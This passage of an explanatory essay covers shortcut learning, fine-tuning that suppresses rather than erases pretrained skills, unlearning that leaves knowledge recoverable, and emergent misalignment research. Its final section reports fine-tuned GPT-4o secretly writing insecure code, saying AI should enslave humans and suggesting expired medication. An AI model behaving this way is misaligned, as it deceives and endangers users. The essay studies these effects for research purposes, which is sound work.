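| Waterbirds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |
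| CelebA, smallest model | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large models | 0% | over 60% |

The large models fitted every exception in the training set but misclassified many new photographs of the same kind. Their average error was still lower than the small models', so a tester who looked only at the average would have chosen the large models.

Model size mattered only when training gave extra weight to rare groups. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA at every model size. The extra weight helped small models but not large ones.

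### Why memorising exceptions can take less weight

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model. Each example has one number for the bird, one for the background and N random numbers. When N is large, the model can use the random numbers to memorise individual examples, as the hand-worked model could with its item-specific weights. Training leads to the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

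The background number is a precise guide to the background, but the bird number is a noisy guide to the bird. A model that uses the background therefore has to memorise only the exceptions. A model that uses the bird has to memorise every example in which noise obscures the bird, including examples from the large groups. If n is the number of examples, e is the number of exceptions, and s² measures the size of the random numbers, the sums of squared weights satisfy

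using the background: at most A + B·e/s²

using the bird: at least C·n/s²

where A, B and C are constants. With 1,000 photographs, for instance, the background rule might leave 50 to memorise and the bird rule 160. The background rule would then need less weight, even though the bird is what determines the label.

The researchers proved that a large enough model of this kind gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model without the random numbers can get less than a quarter of it wrong. The proof applies only when exceptions make up at most about one example in 2,000, a much smaller share than in Waterbirds.

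The model also explains why giving rare groups extra weight fails. The weights determine which errors a small model makes, because it cannot fit every example. A large model can fit them all, and as training continues it approaches the same solution with or without the extra weight.

### When larger models do better

Changing the data removed or reversed this pattern. In simulations with equal numbers of matching and conflicting examples, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones. Large models also stopped being worse when the background predicted the label less reliably than the bird did. When the background numbers were uninformative, a large model again did best.

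Discarding data had the same effect. The researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left less than 5% of the Waterbirds photographs. Larger models then did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all of it. Unlike reweighting, discarding the common examples reduces the number of examples that a model using the bird rule would have to memorise.

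A strong penalty on large weights also helped large models when rare groups counted for more in training, by preventing the models from fitting every training example. But it raised their average error, and it was not enough to fix models trained in the ordinary way. On CelebA, small models did best on the worst group even with the penalty.

The effect of model size also depends on pretraining. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) trained whole networks without giving rare groups extra weight. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group, so size is not harmful in itself. On Waterbirds and a language task, larger networks did better than smaller ones if they were pretrained, and about the same if they were trained from scratch. A larger pretrained network may start with a clearer representation of birds, which would leave it with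 less to memorise.

### Retraining only the last layer

High error on the exceptions could mean that a network never learned to recognise the birds. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on three versions of Waterbirds and replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey.

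| Training photographs with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network recognised the birds almost equally well in all three cases, but a conflicting background could outweigh the bird. Its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 points for "waterbird" and a forest takes away 3, the network labels the picture "landbird", and removing the forest changes the label to "waterbird".

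The researchers then replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on held-out photographs with equal numbers from each group, and left the layers below it unchanged. Worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The lower layers had already represented the birds well enough, but the old last layer had given the background too much weight. The retrained network still had the background features, so the large change in behaviour did not require removing them.

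However, the network may have learned much about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds, because it was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many bird pictures. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that pretraining and architecture greatly affect the quality of the features this method can recover. Strong regularisation was not necessary, and special training methods for rare groups gave little advantage over ordinary training.

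Last-layer retraining also has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Retraining the last layer raised the share of answers based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training a whole network on pictures without useful textures raised it to 81.4%. Some of the bias towards texture must therefore lie in earlier layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly reports that early layers tend to encode the shortcut and later ones to lose the better feature.

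### Simplicity bias

Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the shortcut is less noisy than the better feature, but acknowledged that it might instead be simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this second possibility in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simpler if it can separate the classes with fewer straight pieces of boundary.

In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. Four kinds of network all used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell them apart with 95.4% accuracy.

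Networks could rely on a simple feature even when it was less reliable than a complex one. In artificial data, one simple feature gave the right answer for 95% of examples, while each of many complex features was always right. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. They reached 98.4 to 99.9% on the training examples, so they had fitted most of the exceptions there in a way that did not carry over to new examples. By the counting argument of Sagawa and colleagues, the networks should have used a complex feature, because that would have left no exceptions to memorise. The choice of rule therefore depends on how easily gradient descent finds each one, as well as on the number of exceptions.

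*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. A network could rely more on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time than on a feature that was right 90% of the time if the shortcut was sufficiently available. Deeper networks and nonlinear ones were more biased towards the shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and tested which features the networks had learned. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong, as the earlier results suggested. But a new last layer could still identify the lower half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. The new layer was less accurate for cars and trucks, unless 1 or 5% of the training pictures broke the digit rule. A few exceptions were therefore enough to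 make these networks learn the harder feature without pretraining.

### What happens to the shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses mathematically how the two rules compete during training. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. A two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the common examples confidently, their gradients shrink, and the correct rule develops slowly. If the share of exceptions tends to zero as the number of inputs per example grows, accuracy on the exceptions also tends to zero, even with data that would have been enough to learn the correct rule had there been no shortcut.

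LaBonte and Muthukumar's preliminary evidence suggests that, if the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule without forgetting the shortcut. The rule and the shortcut occupy separate groups of neurons. This is more like overriding the shortcut than replacing it, but the override is a general rule that also applies to new exceptions.

Memorised exceptions have a narrower effect. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues switched off up to three channels in a network trained on Waterbirds. This changed accuracy on one group of training exceptions by up to 12 percentage points, but on the common groups by at most 2.2. Accuracy on new exceptions stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the channels had mainly helped the network classify particular training photographs.

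This network correctly classified 48% of landbirds on water in training and 36% of new ones. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 70% and 57%. Most of its correct answers on these exceptions therefore came from something that also worked on new photographs, and memorisation explains only the rest. A network can keep a generalisation that a minority of examples contradicts while memorising some of those examples and partly learning a better rule.

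### Current vision and language models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, in which most shortcuts have many exceptions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models without further training. In the harder of two shortcut tests, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object could mislead. Worst-group accuracy was almost uncorrelated with model size (0.05) and moderately correlated with the amount of training data (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The tested models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest ones.

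Chat models that accept pictures have similar problems. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Leading models of the time counted correctly in only 17% of cases. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models already had some of the ability to answer correctly, as with the grey backgrounds in Waterbirds. More reasoning before answering raised accuracy to about 40%, but very long reasoning lowered it.

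Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of shortcut from everyday pictures, such as an umbrella that leads a model to say it is raining when the day is sunny. All 15 models tested, including GPT-4o and o3, scored below chance on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score of 15% is uninformative because the researchers picked the questions from its mistakes. On newly generated pictures with the same shortcuts, the best model scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions.

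They also fine-tuned a smaller model on pictures where some of these shortcuts failed. Its accuracy on shortcuts missing from the fine-tuning data rose from 35% to 78%, so it had learned more than a list of exceptions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the shortcuts often help, fell by about 14 points. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features in the prompt raised its accuracy from 16% to 42% without changing its weights.

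Text-only models also use shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns or shuffled the words in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Large language models kept much of their accuracy, except for one that reasoned before answering. The same happened on 368 new questions, so the models could not simply have memorised the tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the questions contain clues that give away the answer, and that these results are better evidence about the tests than about the models.

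In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) reduced models' reliance on shortcuts without retraining them. They had a second model rewrite each input with different values of the misleading feature, then took a weighted average of the original model's answers. The results came close to those of models fine-tuned on balanced data, so the original models must have been able to use better features when the shortcut no longer dominated.

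### From a few exceptions to every photograph

A variant of the hand-worked model shows what could happen as the exceptions become more common. It has one weight for the background, one for the bird and a separate weight for each photograph, all starting at zero. The background is a precise cue worth +1 or −1. The bird cue has the same average size, plus random noise with variance 1, so on its own it would misjudge 16% of birds. If m is the share of photographs that contradict the background rule, and q = 1 − 2m, then with the squared loss and very many photographs, gradient descent ends at

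background weight = q/(2 − q²)

bird weight = (1 − q²)/(2 − q²)

The individual weights memorise whatever these two leave over. The table gives the errors on new photographs.

| Share contradicting the rule | Background weight | Bird weight | Error when bird and background conflict | Error when they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.16 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
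| 20% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 48% | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | −0.37 | 0.39 | 3% | 48% |
| 95% | −0.76 | 0.16 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

When only a few photographs contradict the background rule, the model keeps the rule and memorises the exceptions. When equal numbers follow and contradict the rule, the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so the model ignores it. The model is best at learning to classify by the bird itself around this point. When more than half the photographs contradict the rule, the background becomes useful again in the opposite direction. If every photograph contradicts the rule, the model learns that water means a landbird, and it no longer needs to use the bird's appearance or memorise any answers.

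Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, observed a small part of this range in networks that had first learned to classify gender. Changing a measure of one facial attribute's correlation with gender in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cut the resulting bias almost in half, with no loss of performance. But *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases could persist after fine-tuning on data without them. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the biases persisted because some layers were frozen. Their own tests measured only the networks' outputs, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning removed the old associations or outweighed them.

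The starting point also matters when every photograph breaks the rule. Suppose the model begins with a weight of 1 on both cues, and the bird cue has no noise. On a duck in a forest, the cues cancel. Gradient descent corrects this by lowering the background weight to 0.5 and raising the bird weight to 1.5. The background rule is now half as strong, but a picture of an empty lake still pushes the answer towards "waterbird". If the bird cue is slightly noisy and there are enough photographs, further training slowly lowers both weights until the background rule has reversed and the bird no longer affects the answer.

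## Fine-tuning that contradicts what a model learned before

In the last bird calculation, the model already used the background rule before it was trained on data that contradicted that rule. Language models are usually in that position when developers fine-tune them. Pre-training on huge amounts of text has taught them to continue an insult with another insult, or to complete a sentence about a stranger's favourite sport with the name of a sport. A developer who wants different behaviour then trains them on examples of it.

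With the verbs, the sums and the bird photographs, part of the training data supported the old rule. Here, for the first time, every new example contradicts a regularity the model has already learned, and the text it learned this from is no longer in the training data to counteract the new examples. But fine-tuning also makes smaller updates, because its learning rate is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pre-training.

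### Counting a's and adding a constant

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues used tasks so simple that they knew beforehand what each network could do. They built one network without training by using Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer. This network counted the letter a in a string, and they fine-tuned it to give the number of b's instead. In one version, the number of b's differed from the number of a's by the same amount in every training string. Every example then contradicted the old answer, but the network could fit them all by counting a's and adding a constant.

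The network did this. At a learning rate of 0.01, it gave the right answer for 98.3% of new strings with the fixed difference but only 0.2% of strings without it. It still attended to the a's and almost ignored the b's. Setting a single weight to zero raised its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. When trained on strings with no fixed difference, the network learned to count b's with 98.8% accuracy, though it still attended to the a's.

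Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper. The term is broader than "override" because a wrapper can cancel the old skill's output or turn it into something new.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a Transformer of about three million weights that had learned to count during pre-training. Each input began with an instruction that named the task and the letter. In pre-training, the letter was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%. In fine-tuning, the task was always to count b's, and every string had one more b than a. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, the network answered 99.9% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy at counting a's in ordinary strings had fallen from 100% to 2.3%.

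Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance at counting a's and damaged the new skill. The researchers chose the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task, so we would expect some improvement. But deleting so few neurons could not have rebuilt a skill that fine-tuning had destroyed. A simple classifier could also recover the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers.

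Retraining also restored the old skill of counting a's. This took about 3,000 steps in networks that had rarely counted b's in pre-training, and 100 to 1,000 steps in networks that had often done so. A comparison network that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Having counted a's before was therefore a large advantage in some runs and a modest one in others.

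### Training on wrong answers

In those runs with learned counting, fine-tuning left out requests for the number of a's. A further experiment contradicted the old skill directly, using examples that asked for the number of a's but gave the number of b's as the correct answer. Retraining restored the original skill about as quickly as before, and faster than a network could learn it from scratch. The number of a's also remained readable inside the network in most runs. It became less readable at the higher of two learning rates when pre-training had rarely included b's.

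Direct contradiction made a large difference to the behaviour of the story-writing models. After fine-tuning on stories without twists, a model still wrote a twist 44% of the time when asked for one. When the researchers added requests for a twist to training stories that had none, the figure dropped to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen a twist in pre-training. After thirty steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote a twist 56% of the time and the model that had never seen one in pre-training did so 31% of the time, though the percentages are noisy.

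The suppression can be surprisingly narrow, affecting a skill only when the request is worded in a particular way. In another run, three symbols all meant "count" during pre-training. One appeared with every letter and the other two only with a. The researchers fine-tuned the network to count b's using the first symbol. Afterwards it failed to count a's when the request used that symbol, but counted them perfectly when it used either of the others, provided that b's had been common in pre-training.

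Pre-training examples mixed into the fine-tuning data act as contrast data. The researchers tried mixes with 50%, 10% and 0.1% pre-training examples, and the networks that had rarely counted b's lost more of the old skill as that share fell.

### When the old skill disappeared

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate could destroy a skill permanently. Gentle retraining restored the compiled network's original way of counting after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1.

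Another compiled network ranked the letters in a string and read off the fifth. The researchers fine-tuned it to read off a different position. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it kept the ranking step, changed the reading step and reached 91.1% accuracy. At 0.1, it reached 99.3% but lost the original ranking step. Both versions replaced the old rule, but the one trained at the lower rate reused most of the original computation. A network trained to add could similarly reuse most of its computation while learning to give answers that are all one too high.

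The next table covers networks that had often counted both letters in pre-training. Fine-tuning again trained them to count only b's, in strings with one more b than a. All three networks reached 100% on new strings of that kind.

| Learning rate | Counts a's correctly after 1,000 steps | Counts a's correctly after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% | 97.6% |
| 0.00001 | 99.6% | 41.2% |
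| 0.0001 | 49.5% | 19.0% |

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of collapse catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on new data ruins performance on old tasks. The figures measure only behaviour, so some of the loss may come from a wrapper that leaves the old ability intact, and some may be real damage.

### Steering around toxic text

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied a task much closer to ordinary language use than counting letters. It examined how training reduces toxic text in GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers.

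Each layer of the model contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two sets of weights: a key, which determines which internal states activate it, and a value, which is a vector the neuron adds to the model's state when active, making some words more likely. To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal states for about 500,000 online comments, then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's "toxic" direction. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the model's final state lowered the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors contribute to toxic text.

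The training method was direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In every pair, the preferred continuation was harmless and the other was toxic. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had dropped to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

The toxic vectors had barely changed. Their cosine similarity with the originals was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. This proves little on its own, because the same was true of all the model's weights, including those responsible for the new behaviour. Better evidence is that the neurons carrying the toxic vectors had become much less active. On prompts that used to activate them, the model's internal state had shifted away from the region their keys respond to.

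The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of the corresponding neurons were almost inactive on these prompts, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative output rather than exactly zero. If its output is −0.05, a change to its value vector moves the model's state by a twentieth of that change in the opposite direction. Thousands of these small effects add up to an override that, unlike the wrappers in the counting networks, has no single location.

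Lee and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the difference. Preference optimisation penalises the model for drifting far from a frozen copy of itself, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. The penalty may not be essential, because in the linear model gradient descent already tends to make many small changes rather than one large one when many weights can produce the same result. Running the same training with and without the penalty would help settle the question.

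The data probably helped to preserve the old machinery as well. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and the preferred continuations were the model's own usual output. Training therefore rewarded the model for continuing to write as it already did, apart from the toxicity. Yet the override also worked on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so its trigger was not the style of an encyclopaedia. (Fine-tuning on insecure code is a more dramatic case of narrow data with broad effects.)

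### Familiar names and made-up answers

Researchers have also found learned suppression in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, each a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced an answer, then tested the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

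Pre-training teaches the model to guess. Given the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, with no sign that it is part of a conversation, the model supplies "pickleball". It has no information about anyone of that name, but in ordinary text such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. Fine-tuning trains the model not to guess when it answers as an assistant. In that role, it apologises that it can find no record of him.

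Features related to sport still push the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The conversation format alone switches this group on, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model says "basketball".

This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. Suppose a plausible guess scores 2 and declining scores 3 by default, so the model declines when it doesn't know the name. A familiar name lowers the score for declining to 1, whether or not the model has the fact, so the model answers. If it has the fact, the answer will probably be right, but otherwise it will be plausible and false.

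This appears to have happened when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Features for familiar names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they strengthened the same features in the question about Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

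Fine-tuning for an assistant includes both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline, so it supplies contrast data. The suppression still came to depend on whether the model recognises a name, which is an imperfect signal because a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer.

The evidence for the circuit is good but incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also did not follow the circuit through training. Dictionaries of features derived from pre-training text alone contained very few features for refusal, although the model had features for many separate kinds of harm. This supports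 the idea that fine-tuning built the circuit from existing parts.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Unlearning means trying to remove particular information from a trained model while keeping its general abilities. Retraining the model from scratch without the information would work, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that this is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. Developers therefore fine-tune the model against the information, which directly tests whether contradicting what a model has learned erases it.

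In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues tried to make Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so that the correct text becomes less likely. Another replaces the correct labels with random ones, so every example contradicts what the model learned. They applied each method to 100 batches of text in turn, then briefly retrained the model on the same text. The model's accuracy on this text was 78.9% at the start.

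| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Random labels | 0.000003 | 0.4% | 80.5% |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0% | 4.3% |

The two models trained on random labels behaved almost identically after unlearning, and only retraining revealed the difference between them. At the lower learning rate, random labels had reduced accuracy on text outside the retraining data from 65.5% to 0.7%. Retraining brought it back to 65.3%, so the model must have kept most of what it needed. The recovery of the retraining text itself is not conclusive, because retraining could have taught the model that text afresh.

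The higher learning rate did lasting damage, but the damage was not selective. Accuracy on the other text also fell to zero and stayed below 3%. The model could no longer learn even the text the researchers were retraining it on, at least in the time they allowed. This kind of forgetting is better evidence of general damage to the network than of what happens to a single regularity.

Selective and permanent forgetting was hard to achieve. The method that came closest changes only the most influential weights and also trains on text the model should keep. It reduced accuracy to 37.8% on the unwanted text and only to 55.9% on the other text. Retraining on the other text raised accuracy on the unwanted text to only 46.9%, but this was an easier test than the one in the table because the retraining data did not include the unwanted text. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the unwanted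 text was enough to restore performance.

A test that avoids retraining comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. It needs three models: one that learned a fact, one that never saw it, and one that has gone through unlearning. The researchers copy the internal activations of another model into the model that learned the fact, one layer at a time, and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. For each layer,

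share erased = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the untaught model's activations

If the untaught model's activations lower the log-probability of the answer by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter of the fact at that layer. The overall score averages the layers, giving more weight to those where the untaught model's activations lower the log-probability more. As a check, the researchers scored a model that had never seen half of the facts, and it got 0.496.

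They compared this score with 19 others. When one model had seen the facts and another had not, this score ranked them correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a common measure of how similar two models' activations are and 50% for chance. Xu and colleagues used that common measure, among others, to argue that knowledge had survived inside their models, so their retraining results are stronger evidence for that claim.

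Case studies with the new score found knowledge that other measures had missed. They also showed that the depth of erasure varied with the type of prompt, even for a single method. Lee, Kim and Jo also describe an earlier experiment by Hong and colleagues that closely resembles the toxicity result. In that experiment, unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the last layers were active, but not the value vectors that held the knowledge.

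*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes such results to "cover layers", which hide knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. This fits how gradient descent works, because once a later layer suppresses the answer, the layers that store it receive little gradient. The paper proposes moving the blocks that hold the most unwanted knowledge back into the original model, which has no cover layers, and training against that knowledge again. It reports more thorough removal and less recovery after retraining.

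### How the linear model compares

The linear model predicts that a regularity has to exist before training can override it, and the results of the story experiments are consistent with this. The model that had never seen a twist behaved like the suppressed model until retraining, after which the two behaved differently.

Its multi-layer version makes a riskier prediction, that a stronger regularity loses a larger fraction of its strength. Results from the counting networks don't support this. Networks that had often counted both letters in pre-training were almost perfect at counting a's after both 50,000 and 200,000 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on b's for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, using strings with no fixed difference. Accuracy at counting a's fell to 73.7% in the network with less pre-training, but only to 97.5% in the one with more. However,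 accuracy is a crude measure of strength, and longer pre-training may also have separated the two skills.

The clearest disagreement is about the size and number of steps. In the linear model with the squared loss, neither matters once the weights fit the new data. The counting networks all fitted their new data, but how much of the old skill they kept depended heavily on the learning rate, and that skill kept declining after the new one was almost perfect. Part of the reason is probably that language models, like the logistic version of the shop model, train on a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answers. Large steps cause a further problem in deep networks because, as Xu and colleagues point out, small changes in separate layers roughly add up, while large ones also multiply one another's effects.

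No experiment here has properly tested the slow fading that weight decay should cause. Xu and colleagues kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 throughout. Even at their highest learning rate, decay alone would take more than 3,000 steps to shrink a weight by 1%, so it is unlikely to explain why that learning rate did so much more damage.

The models are also a reason for caution about treating fast retraining as evidence that the original regularity survived. In the linear model, an agent with an overridden habit of stealing would relearn it in the shop no faster than an agent that had never stolen, because both start with an output of 0 and all their weights have the same slope. When the weights of successive layers multiply, the overridden agent starts relearning faster. With one context feature, S = 1 and r = 1, 45% of the habit survives and relearning starts 2.2 times as fast. If r is 0.1,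 only 5% survives, but relearning starts 20 times as fast, and half of that speed comes from weights that grew while the override was forming. A habit can therefore return quickly even when nearly all of the original regularity has been lost.

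## Fine-tuning on insecure code: a narrow exception or a broad change

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This result tests the idea that gradient descent learns a special case whenever one fits the data.

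Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, discovered the effect in 2025. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without warning the user. Every example contradicts the assistant's usual harmlessness. A model could fit them all by putting flaws in its code and otherwise behaving as before.

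The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested taking expired medication to cure boredom. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave them.

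The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the researchers asked for code. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, reported substantially higher rates for GPT-4.1 in a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models after the same training.

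### The same code, requested for a class

In one control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for insecure code and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure coding. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, so insecure code alone does not produce the broad effect.

Evans's explanation is that a helpful assistant is unlikely to slip flaws into a beginner's code, while a malicious one might. Each training step can therefore improve the fit by making the assistant slightly more malicious. In the control data, a teacher asks for the flawed code, which a helpful assistant would also write, so training on those data creates much less pressure towards malice. To fit the insecure code, the assistant would need to be malicious only when writing code, but no training example rewards it for staying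 harmless elsewhere.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients from the two datasets in an open model. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the weights in similar directions, while examples from different datasets tended to push them in unrelated or opposing directions. Giordani subtracted the average gradient before making the comparison, which can make a modest difference between two groups look like opposition. But the answers in both datasets were identical, so any consistent difference must come from the users' requests.

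### Why a fitting exception may not be enough

A variant of the shop model shows how a narrow task can cause a broad change. One weight acts in every conversation, through a feature of strength p. Another acts only when the user asks for code, through a feature of strength r. Both start at 0, and every training example is a request for code that requires an output of 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the share of the new behaviour that also appears outside coding is

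share that spreads = p² / (p² + r²)

If the features are equally strong, half of the new behaviour spreads. If p is 3 and r is 1, 90% spreads. A change confined to code would then move the weights a distance of 1, and a purely general change would move them 0.333. Gradient descent finds a mixture of the two that moves them 0.316. These distances match those in the shop with nine context features, except that the override, rather than the general change, was the shorter of the two pure moves there.

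The model also predicts a stronger effect in conversations that resemble the training data. Consistent with this, Evans reports that models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers put the same questions into a coding template.

### Forcing a model to learn only the exception

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to misbehave only within the training task. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

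Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the model's bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the bad advice was diluted 1:12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Directly penalising changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine worked better. The researchers wrote questions and answers on other subjects that closely matched the medical ones. During training, they penalised the model whenever its output probabilities on these examples moved away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Gradient descent can therefore reach a narrow solution when this penalty is added.

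With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. The broad change was already present, but too weak to affect the answers.

The team used two fine-tuning methods. One adds the same learned vector to the model's internal state on every input. The other, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. With either method, removing the addition restores the original model exactly. The narrow and general solutions therefore both leave the original weights unchanged, and they differ in how widely the addition changes the model's behaviour.

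### Efficiency and stability

Turner and colleagues used two measures to compare the two solutions in three set-ups: the added vector, a very small LoRA and a larger LoRA.

- **Efficiency** is the ability to reach a low training loss with a small change to the weights. The researchers multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss at each size. The general solution always reached a lower loss at its best size, and that size was usually smaller.
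- **Stability** is the ability to keep the loss low when noise disturbs the learned change. The researchers replaced the change x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original change remains. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups.

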